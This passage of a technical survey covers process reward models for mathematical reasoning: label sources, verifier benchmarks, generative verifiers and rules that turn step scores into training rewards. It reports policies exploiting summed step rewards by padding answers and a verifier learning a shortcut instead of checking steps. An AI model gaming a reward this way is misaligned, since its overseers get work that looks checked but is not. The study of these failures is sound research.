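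The Monte Carlo and judge labels can be compared most directly, because they were applied to the same solutions. PRM800K differs from the Qwen data in its problems and in the model that wrote the solutions, so the ten-point gap between human and judge labels may not be entirely due to the labels. The judge was also much larger than the PRM and scored 61.2 on ProcessBench itself, so the 7B PRM trained on its labels gained only part of its ability.

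The best-of-8 results are within 1.6 points of each other, and all are below the 66.2% that majority voting achieved. Zhang and colleagues attribute the different ranking to how often the policy's solutions contain reasoning errors. Best-of-8 counts only final answers, so a PRM that rejects a right answer because of bad reasoning can score lower than one that predicts whether the answer will be right.

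### Keeping the solutions on which two methods agree

Monte Carlo labels and LLM judges tend to fail for different reasons. A completer may fail on a hard problem even after a correct step, or recover from a wrong one, whereas a judge may overlook a plausible mistake. Zhang and colleagues therefore tried consensus filtering, which keeps a solution only if both methods place the first error at the same step. About 40% of the 860,000 solutions passed. On ProcessBench, the PRM trained on these solutions clearly beat the one trained on all the Monte Carlo labels and roughly matched the one trained on all the judge's labels.

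Filtering favours solutions whose errors lead to a wrong answer. When a solution recovers from a wrong step, the completer is likely to mark the step correct and a good judge is likely to flag it, so the filter drops the solution. Training on filtered data could therefore have made a PRM worse at catching errors in solutions that reach the right answer, but the team's final 7B PRM, trained on such data, caught these errors more often than the other public PRMs the team tested.

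The team then compared hard and soft labels on a larger set of 3 million samples, of which 1.5 million passed the filter. Before filtering, the two kinds of label worked about equally well, as Wang and colleagues had also found. After filtering, hard labels were clearly better. Zhang and colleagues argue that a step is either correct or incorrect, with no degrees in between. If two correct steps lead to success in two and seven of eight completions, their soft labels are 0.25 and 0.875, and the difference reflects chance and the difficulty of the remaining steps. At a true success rate of 50%, an estimate from eight completions has a standard deviation of 18 percentage points. Once a judge has confirmed that both steps are correct, training a PRM to reproduce that difference has no benefit.

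Luo and colleagues got the opposite result. Their PRM classified steps correctly 70.1% of the time with soft labels and 63.3% with hard ones. This may be because they had not filtered their data with a judge. In noisy data, a step that passes because of one lucky completion gets a hard label of 1, but a soft label of 0.125, which marks it as doubtful. The test set was small, though, and the Qwen team saw no such benefit in its own unfiltered data. That team's first trials also used a different loss function for each kind of label, so they may not isolate the effect of the label.

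A hard label also needs a threshold. Math-Shepherd uses the most lenient one possible, accepting a step if at least one of eight completions succeeds. Zhang and colleagues tried every threshold from one to seven successes on the 3 million samples, and results got worse as the threshold rose. Suppose a completer succeeds 30% of the time from a correct step on a hard problem. The step is accepted with probability 0.94 if one success is enough, but 0.19 if four are required. A stricter threshold would also reject more of the wrong steps that a completer can repair, but this benefit evidently did not outweigh the loss of so many correct steps.

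Cleaning and filtering can be combined. When Ding and colleagues filtered 100,000 samples with a 32B judge, a PRM trained on their cleaned Monte Carlo labels scored 60.8 on ProcessBench, compared with 52.5 for one trained on ordinary Monte Carlo labels.

### Labels from formal tools

In formal logic, a program can determine whether a step follows from earlier ones without knowing how the solution ends. Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient PRM Training Data Synthesis via Formal Verification*, used this to build a dataset called FoVer-40K. One of their examples gives three premises, "A implies B", "B implies C" and "A", and asks whether C follows. A model answers yes, in two steps:

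1. From "A implies B" and "A", infer B.
2. From "B" and "A implies B", infer C.

A solver called Z3 tests each step by looking for a case in which the premises are true and the conclusion is false. It finds no such case for step 1, so the step is valid. It finds one for step 2, where A and B are true and C is false. The model should have cited "B implies C". The final answer is still right because C follows from the three premises together, so an outcome check would pass the solution.

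The dataset contains 40,000 steps, half of them wrong. Half of the steps come from logic puzzles and were checked by Z3. The proof assistant Isabelle checked the rest, which come from formal proofs that a proposed answer to a grade-school word problem is right. Two small language models wrote the solutions, so the mistakes are ones that models really make. Each label concerns only the step itself, so a valid step after an error still counts as correct, unlike under the first-error convention.

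Training on these formal steps also helped with ordinary written mathematics. Kamoi and colleagues measured how often a PRM ranks a random correct step from ProcessBench above a random wrong one. Training raised this rate from 67.4% to 77.3% for a PRM built on Llama 3.1 8B and from 75.9% to 85.8% for one built on Qwen 2.5 7B. The gains in choosing among seven solutions to mathematics problems were smaller, at 1.4 to 1.7 points. The baselines were the same language models without PRM training, so the experiment shows that formal labels are useful, but not that they are better than other labels.

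*Process-Driven Autoformalization in Lean 4* (2024) uses a compiler to label the steps in translations of ordinary mathematics into Lean 4, a language for computer-checked proofs. When a translation does not compile, the position of the first error determines the label of each step, whereas an outcome label would mark the whole attempt as a failure. A translation that compiles is valid Lean, but it may not mean the same as the original.

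Formal checks can miss faulty reasoning when the resulting equation is correct, as in step 3 of the algebra example. If x ≠ 3, the equation x + 3 = 8 does follow from (x² − 9)/(x − 3) = 8, so a checker given only the equations would pass the step. It could catch the mistake only if the formal version of the step also included the false rule about fractions.

### Planting the error

Another way to know where an error is is to insert it deliberately. In *Verifiable Counterfactual Supervision for Process Reward Models*, Chi and Wang (2026) start from a chain of logical steps that a symbolic prover has verified. They corrupt one step, for example by changing its conclusion or applying its rule backwards. The prover then recomputes every later step as if the corrupted one were true. Suppose a chain derives that Rex is a dog, therefore a mammal, and therefore warm-blooded. If the inserted error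 makes Rex a reptile, the next step becomes "Rex is cold-blooded", which is false but follows from the error.

For most types of error, the prover also checks whether the corrupted conclusion follows from the earlier steps anyway. If it does, the program discards the example. A language model translates the correct and corrupted chains into ordinary English, using the same names and background for both so that they differ only in their reasoning. The PRM learns from these pairs, which are identical up to a known first error.

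On seven logic benchmarks, using PRMs trained on this data as selectors instead of the untrained models raised average best-of-8 accuracy from 52.8% to 59.1% for Llama 3.1 8B and from 56.7% to 61.5% for Qwen 2.5 7B. The best PRMs trained on mathematical data reached 57.5% and 61.0%. Transfer to mathematics was weak. The Llama model's F1 on ProcessBench rose from 4.1 to 10.0 with 5,000 training examples and to 19.2 with 20,000, still below every PRM in the Qwen team's comparison.

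Kamoi and colleagues object that planted errors are artificial. Chi and Wang concede that their templates may not cover the range of mistakes language models make, and that the method suits subjects with an explicit logical form. The weak transfer is consistent with both concerns, though the move from logic to mathematics could also explain it.

### Learning from a model's own judgement

Gadetsky and colleagues dispense with both step labels and reference answers. They rely on the probabilities that an ordinary language model assigns to the words "correct" and "incorrect", written as "+" and "−". To test the guess that the first error is at step j, a program puts a "+" after each earlier step and a "−" after step j, and reads off how probable the model finds these marks:

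$$S(j) = \log p_j^{-} + \sum_{t<j} \log p_t^{+}$$

For the guess that there is no error, every step gets a "+". The score is the logarithm of the first-error probability, calculated as in the algebra example in the first section, but with probabilities from an ordinary language model instead of a trained PRM.

The method so far is a form of LLM judge. The new part is to have the model score about 13 solutions together, in one long text that includes the guessed marks. The earlier solutions and their marks serve as examples for the later ones, so the model gives a consistent set of good guesses a higher score than it would if it scored them one at a time. The PRM, which starts as a copy of the same model with some added trainable weights, proposes an error position for each solution. Reinforcement learning then trains the PRM to propose positions with a high joint score.

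If every solution in the batch is marked as having its error at step 1, or none is marked as having an error, the marks form a simple pattern that the language model can easily continue, so the score is high whatever the solutions contain. To prevent this, the training method adds a penalty when more than about three quarters of a batch falls into these two cases. It also rewards the PRM for keeping its predictions uncertain, because without this reward it settled on fixed answers early in training.

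The team trained a 14B model on the solutions in PRM800K without their labels. Its F1 scores on the four parts of ProcessBench average 48.4, compared with 37.2 when the same model judged each solution separately. That average is slightly above that of the Qwen team's PRM trained on judge labels and well below that of its PRM trained on human labels, though both of those PRMs were half the size and started from a model specialized in mathematics. The method is unsupervised in that it uses no step labels or reference answers. It still depends on what the language model learned about mathematics in its own training, so the PRM can learn to accept mistakes that the language model consistently accepts.

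### What the labels cost and what they mean

| Source | What it needs | What the label "correct" means |
|---|---|---|
| Human annotators | people who can follow the subject | a person found the step sound |
| Monte Carlo | reference answers and many completions | the completer could still reach the answer |
| LLM judge | a strong model to read each solution | the judge found the step sound |
| Formal tools | problems and steps in a formal language | the step follows from the premises it cites |
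| Planted errors | a prover and a set of error templates | the step belongs to a verified chain or precedes the planted error |
| Unsupervised PRM | solutions and a capable language model | the model finds the mark plausible alongside those on other solutions |

Published computing times are hard to compare, but they give a sense of scale. Ding and colleagues needed 374.5 hours of GPU time to generate and label their 197,000 solutions, or about two days on one machine with eight GPUs. Gadetsky and colleagues trained their unsupervised PRM in about 5.5 hours on eight newer GPUs, compared with 4.25 hours for an ordinary PRM on the same solutions. Training without labels therefore took about ten more GPU hours, not counting the time to generate the solutions. Formal tools can check a step without further calls to a language model, but it is hard to find problems that can be stated formally.

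Human, judge and formal labels are all meant to show whether a step is sound, and differ in who or what decides. Monte Carlo labels measure how useful a step is to one particular completer, the model that finishes the solution from that step. On easy problems the useful steps are mostly the sound ones, which is why Monte Carlo labels did so well on GSM8K, but on olympiad problems the completers too often failed to reach the correct answer from sound steps.

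## How well do step verifiers find errors?

The comparison of label sources used *ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), which gives a verifier a problem and a solution split into steps. The verifier must return the number of the earliest wrong step or report that every step is correct.

In one case, the problem is to find a whole number n between 0 and 180 for which cos n° = cos 568°. A model correctly subtracts 360° to get cos 208°. In its third step, it gets cos 28° by using the rule cos θ = cos(180° − θ), which is false because the two values have opposite signs. The correct answer is n = 152. The verifier gets the case right only if it names step 3.

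### Scoring the search for the first error

The problems come from GSM8K, MATH and two collections of olympiad-level problems, OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH. Twelve open models wrote the solutions. Experts with doctoral-level knowledge of mathematics marked the first error in each. The team kept a solution only if three of at most five experts agreed, and discarded about 30%.

A verifier can do well on sound solutions by accepting everything, or on flawed ones by being suspicious of everything. The F1 score guards against both because it is the harmonic mean of the accuracies on the two kinds of solution. The PRM trained on the human labels of PRM800K located the error in 29.8% of flawed Omni-MATH solutions and accepted 86.1% of sound ones, so its score is

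$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times 29.8 \times 86.1}{29.8 + 86.1} \approx 44.3$$

The ordinary average would be about 58. A verifier that accepted every solution would have an ordinary average of 50 but an F1 of 0.

PRMs did badly on the benchmark when it appeared. Averaged over the four parts, Math-Shepherd's PRM scored 31.5 and the PRM trained on human labels scored 56.5. LLM judges did better: GPT-4o scored 61.9, and o1-mini, an OpenAI model trained to reason at length before it answers, scored 87.9. The Qwen team's later PRMs, trained on consensus-filtered data, scored 73.5 for the 7B version and 78.3 for the 72B version, above GPT-4o but still below o1-mini.

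More recent general models have not clearly improved on o1-mini. *LeanPRM* (Lafuente-Mercado, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) reports scores of 84.9 for Claude Sonnet 5, 84.7 for Claude Fable 5.1 and 79.8 for GPT-5.6 Sol. It used a different prompt, which may explain part of this, but the human labels probably limit the scores too. Among the flawed Omni-MATH solutions that the ProcessBench team kept, the first three experts agreed on only 47.8%, and the team warns that some labels may be wrong. Above about 80, a gap of a few points is weak evidence that one verifier is better at mathematics than another.

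### Planted faults and frontier proofs

Song, Su and colleagues (2025) built *PRMBench* to find out which kinds of mistake a verifier misses, since ProcessBench does not record this. They took correct solutions from PRM800K and had GPT-4o rewrite them with a specified fault. The benchmark has 6,216 problems with 83,456 step labels in nine categories. The faults include false statements, contradictions between steps, missing conditions, circular arguments and redundant steps. One category contains only alternative correct solutions, which a verifier should accept.

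The overall score combines performance on correct and faulty steps. People scored 83.8. The best models in the original test, o1-mini and an experimental Gemini 2.0 model, scored 68.8, although o1-mini was tested on only 394 of the problems. The Qwen team's 72B PRM came close with 68.2. Some other PRMs rarely flagged any steps as wrong. ReasonEval-7B, for example, accepted 95.5% of correct steps but flagged only 21.2% of wrong ones.

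The Qwen PRM averaged 73.9 on the categories about false or inconsistent statements, but only 50.4 on redundant steps, which is about what random guessing would score. The low score is not clearly a failing, because a redundant step is still correct and a PRM trained to judge correctness should accept it. *PRMBench* also draws on PRM800K, which some PRMs were trained on, so *Process Reward Models Meet Planning* (2026) leaves those models out of its comparison.

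The 2026 results on *PRMBench* are close together. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues scored verifiers by how often they found the first error, a stricter measure than the original. The four commercial models they tested scored between 47.1% and 48.6%, and a 4-billion-parameter verifier they trained scored 47.4%. The same models differ much more on other benchmarks. Their scores are probably closer on *PRMBench* because it counts some steps as faulty that a reader checking for correctness would accept.

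The solutions in both benchmarks also come from models that are weak by current standards. For *Hard2Verify*, Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) collected 80 recent problems from competitions such as the International Mathematical Olympiad and had GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 attempt them. Most of the problems ask for a proof or another open-ended argument, so there is no short final answer to check. Specialists spent more than 500 hours grading the 1,860 steps in 200 solutions. They marked 780 steps wrong, counting any step that lacked justification or relied on an earlier mistake.

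On the task of finding the first error, the Qwen 72B PRM fell from 78.3 on ProcessBench to 37.3 on another benchmark. Llama 3.3 70B, an open general model, fell from 58.0 to 2.5. GPT-5 did best on the second benchmark, with 69.7. The weaker verifiers failed because they marked almost every step as correct. For example, one solution by Gemini 2.5 Pro treated two polynomials as identical after showing only that they agree at one point, and an open 36B model marked the step as correct.

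Judging whether a whole solution is sound is easier than locating an error in it. The usual measure is balanced accuracy, the average of the verifier's accuracy on sound solutions and its accuracy on flawed ones. GPT-5 reached 89.7% in the original study. In October 2026, Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues measured 86.0% for Claude Fable 5.1 and 85.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol. They used their own prompt, so the lower scores are not evidence that the newer models are worse.

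The benchmarks also define errors differently. On ProcessBench, a missing justification counts as an error only if it affects the validity of the solution, while on *Hard2Verify* it always counts. This difference seems to affect which training data works best. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues trained one 4B verifier on PRM800K and another on proofs whose steps they had labelled with the Lean proof checker, which accepts no gaps. The verifier trained on PRM800K scored higher on ProcessBench (83.0 to 74.9), but the one trained on Lean labels scored higher on *Hard2Verify* (72.8 to 63.1). The training sets also contain different kinds of problems, so the standard of proof may not explain the whole reversal.

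### Why picking right answers is a poor test

Before these benchmarks existed, researchers mostly judged PRMs by best-of-N selection. But on hard problems, a right answer often comes with bad reasoning. Among the ProcessBench solutions with right final answers, experts found a wrong step in 3.5% of those from GSM8K, 18.8% from MATH, 32.2% from OlympiadBench and 51.8% from Omni-MATH.

Suppose a policy writes two solutions to an olympiad problem. Solution A uses an invalid rule but happens to reach the right answer. Solution B contains a subtler mistake and reaches a wrong answer. A PRM that detects the invalid rule but misses the subtler mistake will pick B, which is a failure under best-of-N evaluation. A PRM that misses both errors may well pick A, which is a success.

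Zhang and colleagues measured how often PRMs detect a wrong step when the final answer is right. Math-Shepherd's PRM located the error in 13.9% of such cases, a 7B PRM from Skywork in 27.8%, and the PRM trained on human labels in 38.2%. Only the Qwen team's own final PRMs exceeded 50%, with 53.9% for the 7B version and 58.1% for the 72B version. These percentages are rough because they are averages over the four parts of ProcessBench, and the GSM8K part has only seven such cases.

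The same study includes an outcome reward model with 72 billion parameters. When it picked among eight solutions, 68.9% of its choices had the right answer, compared with 69.3% for the PRM of that size. The PRM scored twice as high on ProcessBench, which tests the ability to find errors (78.3 against 38.9), but this difference barely showed in the best-of-8 results.

Zhang and colleagues argue that tuning PRMs for best-of-N produces something close to an outcome model. If the score for a solution is the minimum or the product of its step scores, the lowest step score has the most influence. Four of the PRMs they examined gave their lowest score to the final step, which usually states the answer, in more than 40% of solutions. The proportion was much lower for the Qwen team's own PRMs.

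Training labels could also cause this drift, even in a PRM that was not tuned for best-of-N. Math-Shepherd's PRM learned to predict whether a solution will succeed, which is known for certain only when the answer appears. If the answer is wrong, the estimate should be lowest at the end, so the PRM can behave like an outcome model.

Song and colleagues also compared *PRMBench* scores with best-of-8 accuracy across seven PRMs. The rank correlation was −0.05, where 1 would mean identical rankings. Math-Shepherd's PRM had the lowest *PRMBench* score but the second-highest best-of-8 accuracy. However, all seven best-of-8 results were within 2.4 points of each other, so their order may be largely due to chance. The correlation is better evidence that best-of-8 accuracy is too coarse to distinguish PRMs than that good error detection is useless for picking answers.

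### Changing the question or the reasoning

Another way to test a PRM is to edit a solution and see whether the score changes when it should. In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) used GPT-4o to edit ProcessBench solutions for this kind of test. They tested the Skywork 7B PRM, which estimates the chance of success, and the Qwen team's 7B PRM, which looks for the first error. They used the last step's score for Skywork and the lowest step score for Qwen.

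| Edit | Ideal change in score | Skywork PRM | Qwen PRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewording, or adding or removing padding | none | under 0.1 in most cases | under 0.1 in most cases |
| Replacing the question with an unrelated one | large drop | typically a drop of about 0.8 | usually almost none |
| Inserting a false assumption | large drop | varied, and weaker overall | a drop of about 1 in some cases, almost none in many others |

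The first row is encouraging, because outcome reward models often give longer answers higher scores. The other rows show different weaknesses. When the question was replaced and the solution left unchanged, the Qwen PRM usually still gave a high score, even though the solution no longer answered the question. A plausible explanation is that the training data for a PRM that finds the first error cont
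ains only solutions to the question asked, so training never required it to check that the two match. A PRM that estimates the chance of success should give such a solution a low score, because a solution to a different problem is very unlikely to end in the right answer.

Tiwari and colleagues suggest that PRMs mainly detect fluent mathematical writing and do little real checking. These edits support only a weaker claim, because the Qwen PRM gave many false assumptions the lowest possible score, which a detector of fluency alone would not do. Tiwari and colleagues also rely on results from training a policy against these PRMs, which is a much harsher test than editing finished solutions.

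### Verifiers that write out their reasoning

The PRMs described so far read a solution once and return a number for each step. They have no opportunity to redo a calculation or try a counterexample. A generative verifier works more like a person marking an exam:

1. It receives the problem and the numbered steps.
2. It writes a critique, checking each step in turn.
3. It gives each step a label, correct or incorrect, and sometimes adds a verdict on the whole solution.
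4. Optionally, it writes several critiques of the same solution, and a program combines their verdicts.

*Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (Fan, Cong and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the problem is to evaluate 0 raised to a very large positive power. The solution applies the rule that any positive integer to the power 0 is 1, and gives 1 as the answer. The verifier writes that the rule is true but that 0 is the base here, not the exponent. It marks that step and the final answer as wrong.

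The well-known generative verifiers ThinkPRM and GenPRM were trained on critiques written by reasoning models with around 32 billion parameters. ThinkPRM filtered the critiques using human step labels, and GenPRM used Monte Carlo step labels. Generative verifiers of this type therefore still need step labels, as well as a strong model to imitate.

| Verifier | Source of training labels | Output | ProcessBench F1 |
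|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 7B, trained on PRM800K | humans | scores only | 56.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | Monte Carlo and LLM judge | scores only | 78.3 |
| ThinkPRM-14B | humans and a stronger model | critique and labels | 59.1 |
| GenPRM-32B | Monte Carlo and a stronger model | critique and labels | 77.6 |
| Qwen3-4B, trained on PRM800K | humans | critique and labels | 83.0 |
| o1-mini | none for this task | reasoning and answer | 87.9 |

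The verifiers in the table differ in size, age and training data, so the table does not show a simple advantage for writing critiques. GenPRM roughly matches a one-pass PRM more than twice its size, while ThinkPRM barely beats a one-pass PRM half its size. Of the two models trained on PRM800K, the one that only gives scores reached 56.5 and the one that writes critiques reached 83.0, but the critique model, at 4B, is newer and already scored 74.3 before this training.

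Fan and colleagues isolated the effect of written reasoning by giving one untrained 4B model two prompts. The model scored 63.8 when it wrote its reasoning before the labels and 47.5 when it wrote only the labels. Reasoning also lengthened the output, which averaged 1,829 tokens after training, compared with 48 without reasoning. A one-pass PRM writes nothing and scores every step while reading the solution. In a reinforcement learning run with 64 problems per update and eight answers to each, a verifier writing 1,829-token critiques would produce about 940,000 tokens each time.

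Generating several critiques multiplies the compute required, and the benefit depends on the rule used to combine them. Suppose a verifier detects an error in 40% of its critiques, and the critiques are independent. A majority vote of five detects it only 32% of the time. If the verifier detected the error 60% of the time, the vote would raise this to 68%. Voting therefore makes a verifier more consistent, but it does not help with errors that the verifier usually misses.

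Pandit and colleagues found that taking a majority vote over 4 to 16 quick judgements from gpt-oss-20B, an open OpenAI model, did not meaningfully improve results on *Hard2Verify*. Letting the same model reason for longer before it answered raised its F1 on single steps from 59.7 to 70.9. Longer reasoning also raised the larger gpt-oss-120B's F1 from 61.5 to 74.6.

A stricter rule rejects a solution if any critique finds an error. With eight independent critiques, the verifier that detects an error 40% of the time would catch it with probability 1 − 0.6⁸, or 98%. The gain is smaller in practice because critiques by the same model tend to miss the same errors. The rule also rejects more sound solutions. If each critique wrongly finds an error in a sound solution 5% of the time, eight independent critiques would reject it 34% of the time. The rule makes sense for proofs, where one missed error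 can invalidate everything that follows.

### Learning to check steps from final answers

Fan and colleagues then asked whether a generative verifier needs step labels. Their method, TIPS (Thinking-Induced Process Supervision), has the verifier write a critique, a label for every step, and a verdict on the final answer. The reward is 1 if the verdict is right and 0 if wrong. The step labels do not affect the reward.

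Training uses GRPO on groups of critiques of the same solution, so rewarding a correct verdict reinforces the whole critique that led to it. If critiques that find the real mistake reach the correct verdict more often, training makes that kind of checking more likely, even though no one tells the verifier where the mistake is.

The team trained models on 3,200 solutions to MATH training problems, labelled only by whether the final answer was right. This raised the ProcessBench score of Qwen3-4B-Thinking, a small reasoning model, from 60.3 to 85.2, and that of its sister model without built-in long reasoning from 63.8 to 77.7. In the same comparison, GPT-5.4 scored 79.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 79.3 without special training. Uesato and colleagues had seen an early form of this effect, step checking learned from final-answer labels, in their outcome model.

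Fan and colleagues also give a mathematical argument. Let D be whether the final answer is right, Y the true step labels, Z the written critique, and R what the model can already tell before it writes anything. H stands for uncertainty, measured in bits, and Pₑ is the share of wrong verdicts. Then the information about the step labels that the critique adds is at least

$$I(Z;Y\mid R)\;\ge\; H(D\mid R)\;-\;H_b(P_e)\;-\;H(D\mid Y,R)$$

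The first term is large when the outcome is hard to guess without working through the solution. The second term is the uncertainty of a yes-or-no event with probability Pₑ, which is small when most verdicts are right. The third is small when the step labels largely determine whether the answer is right.

The ProcessBench counts give a rough estimate of this bound. Half of the solutions have right answers, so the first term is 1 bit if R contains no information about whether the answer is right. If 10% of verdicts are wrong, the second term is 0.47 bits. On GSM8K, knowing whether a solution contains a wrong step leaves only 0.11 bits of uncertainty about whether its answer is right, so the bound is 0.42 bits. On Omni-MATH, where many flawed solutions still reach the right answer, 0.70 bits remain, so the bound is negative and guarantees nothing.

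TIPS nevertheless scored 80.0 on Omni-MATH, a result the argument does not fully explain. The argument also concerns only the information in the critique, and does not guarantee that the step labels written afterwards use that information.

In further experiments, training without a written critique raised the F1 score by only 0.7 points and made verdicts on final answers worse. With Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an older model, verdicts on final answers improved quickly, but the F1 score peaked early and then fell. The team suspects that the model learned a shortcut for predicting which answers were wrong without properly checking the steps. They suggest stopping training when verdicts no longer improve and critiques start to shorten.

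Better problem-solving does not seem to explain the gain from TIPS. Training the same base model to solve problems, with a reward for right answers, lowered its F1 from 63.8 to 62.8, whereas TIPS raised it to 77.7. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues ran a similar control, and their model's score fell from 74.3 to 71.2.

In a human check of 60 solutions, the less accurate of the two TIPS models located the first error correctly in 47 and explained it accurately in 38, so in at least nine solutions it found the error but gave an inaccurate explanation.

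### Does a strong general judge make a dedicated PRM unnecessary?

A one-pass PRM is no longer the best choice if only accuracy matters. Strong general models beat published one-pass PRMs on ProcessBench, and by a wide margin on *Hard2Verify*. Small generative verifiers can match general models on the short solutions in ProcessBench, but not yet on long proofs. On IMO-GradingBench, which contains olympiad proofs graded by people, the 4B verifier trained on Lean labels reached a balanced accuracy of 66.4%, or 71.8% after longer training on more varied data. The four commercial models scored between 80.7% and 85.4%.

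A larger dedicated verifier, described in *AdvancedMathBench* (2026), has done better. It has 35B parameters and was trained with a reward for critiques that agree with expert analysis. It checks each proof eight times and accepts it only if all eight checks pass. With this procedure, it reached an F1 of 82.1 on held-out proofs and substantially outperformed GPT-5.5 at a very high reasoning setting. Some of that lead may come from the repeated checks rather than the training.

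General models can also improve without training. Naik, Shabadi and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?*, compared judges on olympiad proofs and found balanced accuracies from 76.6% for Qwen3.5-35B, an open model, to 87.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The open models were also less likely to give the same verdict three times in a row. Combining 12 calls with varied prompts, and accepting a proof if at least eight approved it, raised Qwen3.5-35B from 75.5% to 85.2% on one of the datasets. But one strict step-by-step prompt cut GPT-5.2's accuracy by 27.3%, because the model began to reject correct proofs.

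In *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification*, Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues (2026) had a general model rewrite each proof as short blocks, each with its own premises and conclusion, and check the blocks separately. On *Hard2Verify*, this found about 90% of the wrong steps, the same as asking the model to judge the proof directly, but with fewer false alarms. On research papers with known errors, which are longer and harder, checking blocks also found more of the errors than judging the proof directly.

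A strong general model with a well-tested prompt is therefore the sensible default for checking a few hundred finished solutions. The main reason to use a dedicated PRM now is to save compute. Training a policy can require hundreds of thousands of judgements, and a search that scores unfinished solutions needs one after every step. A one-pass PRM uses little enough compute for both, but it misses many errors. A 4B generative verifier is a compromise. It is much more accurate than a one-pass PRM on ordinary competition problems and much smaller than a frontier model, but it still has to write a critique each time.

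## How are step scores turned into a training reward?

During training, the optimizer can't use a PRM's step scores directly, so it needs a rule that assigns credit to each step based on that step's score and the scores around it.

We can compare the rules using two answers to the same question. One is short, with four sound steps that score 0.9 each. The other is padded, with twelve steps that score 0.6 each, most of which restate the problem.

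### Adding up the scores

Reinforcement learning normally values an action by its return, the sum of all rewards from that point to the end. If the reward for each step is its score rₖ, step t of a K-step answer has the return

$$G_t = \sum_{k=t}^{K} r_k$$

Counting from the first step, the short answer receives a reward of 3.6 and the padded answer receives 7.2, so the policy gains more from adding mediocre steps than from writing good ones.

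Discounting later rewards, which is common in reinforcement learning, reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. If each step counts 10% less than the one before, the totals are 3.1 and 4.3.

Rewarding a correct final answer discourages padding only until the extra step scores exceed that reward. In *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024) gave step scores a weight of 1 and a correct answer a weight of 5. With these weights, the short answer earns 8.6 if it is correct, and the padded one earns 7.2 if it is wrong. But if the wrong answer has fifteen padded steps instead of twelve, it earns 9.0, more than the correct one. Policies do learn to exploit this in practice.

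Averaging the scores gives 0.9 and 0.6, which is the desired order. *Save the Good Prefix* (2026) describes a common version for GRPO that adds the average step score to the correctness reward. But this gives the whole answer a single number, which doesn't show which steps were good. Averaging can also reward a different kind of padding. Adding four trivial steps that each score 0.98 to the short answer raises its average from 0.90 to 0.94.

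Gao and colleagues instead cap the scores, using a threshold η:

$$r_k^{\text{clip}} = \min(r_k - \eta,\ 0)$$

With η = 0.8, the short answer receives 0 and the padded answer receives −0.2 twelve times, or −2.4. An extra step can now lower the total but never raise it. The cap also removes differences among good steps, since 0.81 and 0.99 both become 0. Because each doubtful step adds a penalty, a policy could reduce its total penalty by putting the same doubtful material into fewer steps.

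### Rewarding the change in score

Another way to stop the total from growing is to reward each step for the change it makes. The intermediate scores then cancel, which mathematicians call telescoping:

$$(r_2-r_1)+(r_3-r_2)+\dots+(r_K-r_{K-1}) = r_K-r_1$$

Both example answers earn 0 because their scores never change from one step to the next. If the PRM also scores the question alone, for example at 0.5, the first step earns the difference between its score and 0.5. The short answer then earns 0.4 in total and the padded one 0.1, regardless of how many steps they have.

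This idea is much older than language models. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, asked when a designer can add a reward to guide learning without changing which policy is best. Their answer is potential-based shaping. A potential Φ assigns a number to every state, which here means the question plus the steps so far. The extra reward for moving from state s to state s′ is

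$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$$

where γ is the discount factor. Any extra reward of this form leaves the best policy unchanged. Ng and colleagues also showed that any other form can change it, unless one assumes more about the task. Lecture slides from Brown University (2024) give the intuition for the undiscounted case, where a policy that goes round in a circle must earn nothing for the trip.

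Because written answers end, the guarantee also requires every finished answer to have the same potential, normally 0. The simple differences above break this condition because their total includes the last score, which varies from answer to answer. To meet it, the final step must subtract the potential built up so far. The short answer gets +0.4 for its first step, nothing for the next two and −0.9 for the last, a total of −0.5. The padded answer gets +0.1, then nothing for ten steps, then −0.6, which is also −0.5. The total is the same for every possible answer to the question, so only the outcome check can give one answer a higher reward than another.

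Shaping gives the policy feedback at the step that changed its prospects instead of at the end, which can make learning much faster. But the guarantee that shaping preserves the best policy also limits what a PRM can do. If the outcome check accepts both a sound solution and one with a trace error, such as the algebra solution with the false rule about fractions, a properly shaped reward leaves them equally good. Training the policy to prefer the sound one requires changing which policy is best, with the risk that a flawed scorer will change it for the worse.

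The original theorem also assumed a fixed potential. The course notes *Reward Shaping* mention a later extension to potentials that change over time, which would matter if developers retrain the PRM along with the policy.

Gao and colleagues use differences in the opposite direction. Their Delta rule gives each step its own score minus the next step's score. The second-to-last step keeps its full score, and the last step gets only the correctness reward. Summed from any step before the last, the differences cancel to leave that step's own score:

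$$G_k = r_k + \text{correctness reward}$$

The short answer earns 0.9 and the padded one 0.6, before any reward for correctness. The total step reward is bounded, and later padding can't increase the return of an earlier step. This isn't potential-based shaping, though, because the total depends on the first step's score, which the policy can influence. The rule trains the policy to produce steps that score well on their own, whether or not they help reach the answer, and relies on the correctness reward to steer it toward correct answers.

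### Taking the lowest score

People who use a PRM to rank finished solutions often score each solution by its lowest step score. In *Stop Summation*, Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) argue that training should use the same rule. In their method, PURE, every step up to and including the worst one is worth the worst step's score. Later steps are worth 0, because they do not affect the minimum.

To avoid rewriting the training code, PURE transforms the scores first and then adds them up as usual:

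$$r_i^{*} = \frac{e^{-r_i/T}}{\sum_{j=1}^{n} e^{-r_j/T}}\; r_i$$

The fraction is a weight that is largest for the lowest score. T is a temperature, which Cheng and colleagues set to 0.1 in training. As T approaches 0, the worst step keeps its whole score and every other step gets 0, so summing the rewards from the worst step onward, or from any step before it, gives the minimum score.

The weights add up to 1, so the total is a weighted average of the scores and can't exceed the highest one. The short answer's four equal scores become 0.225 each and total 0.9. The padded answer's twelve scores become 0.05 each and total 0.6.

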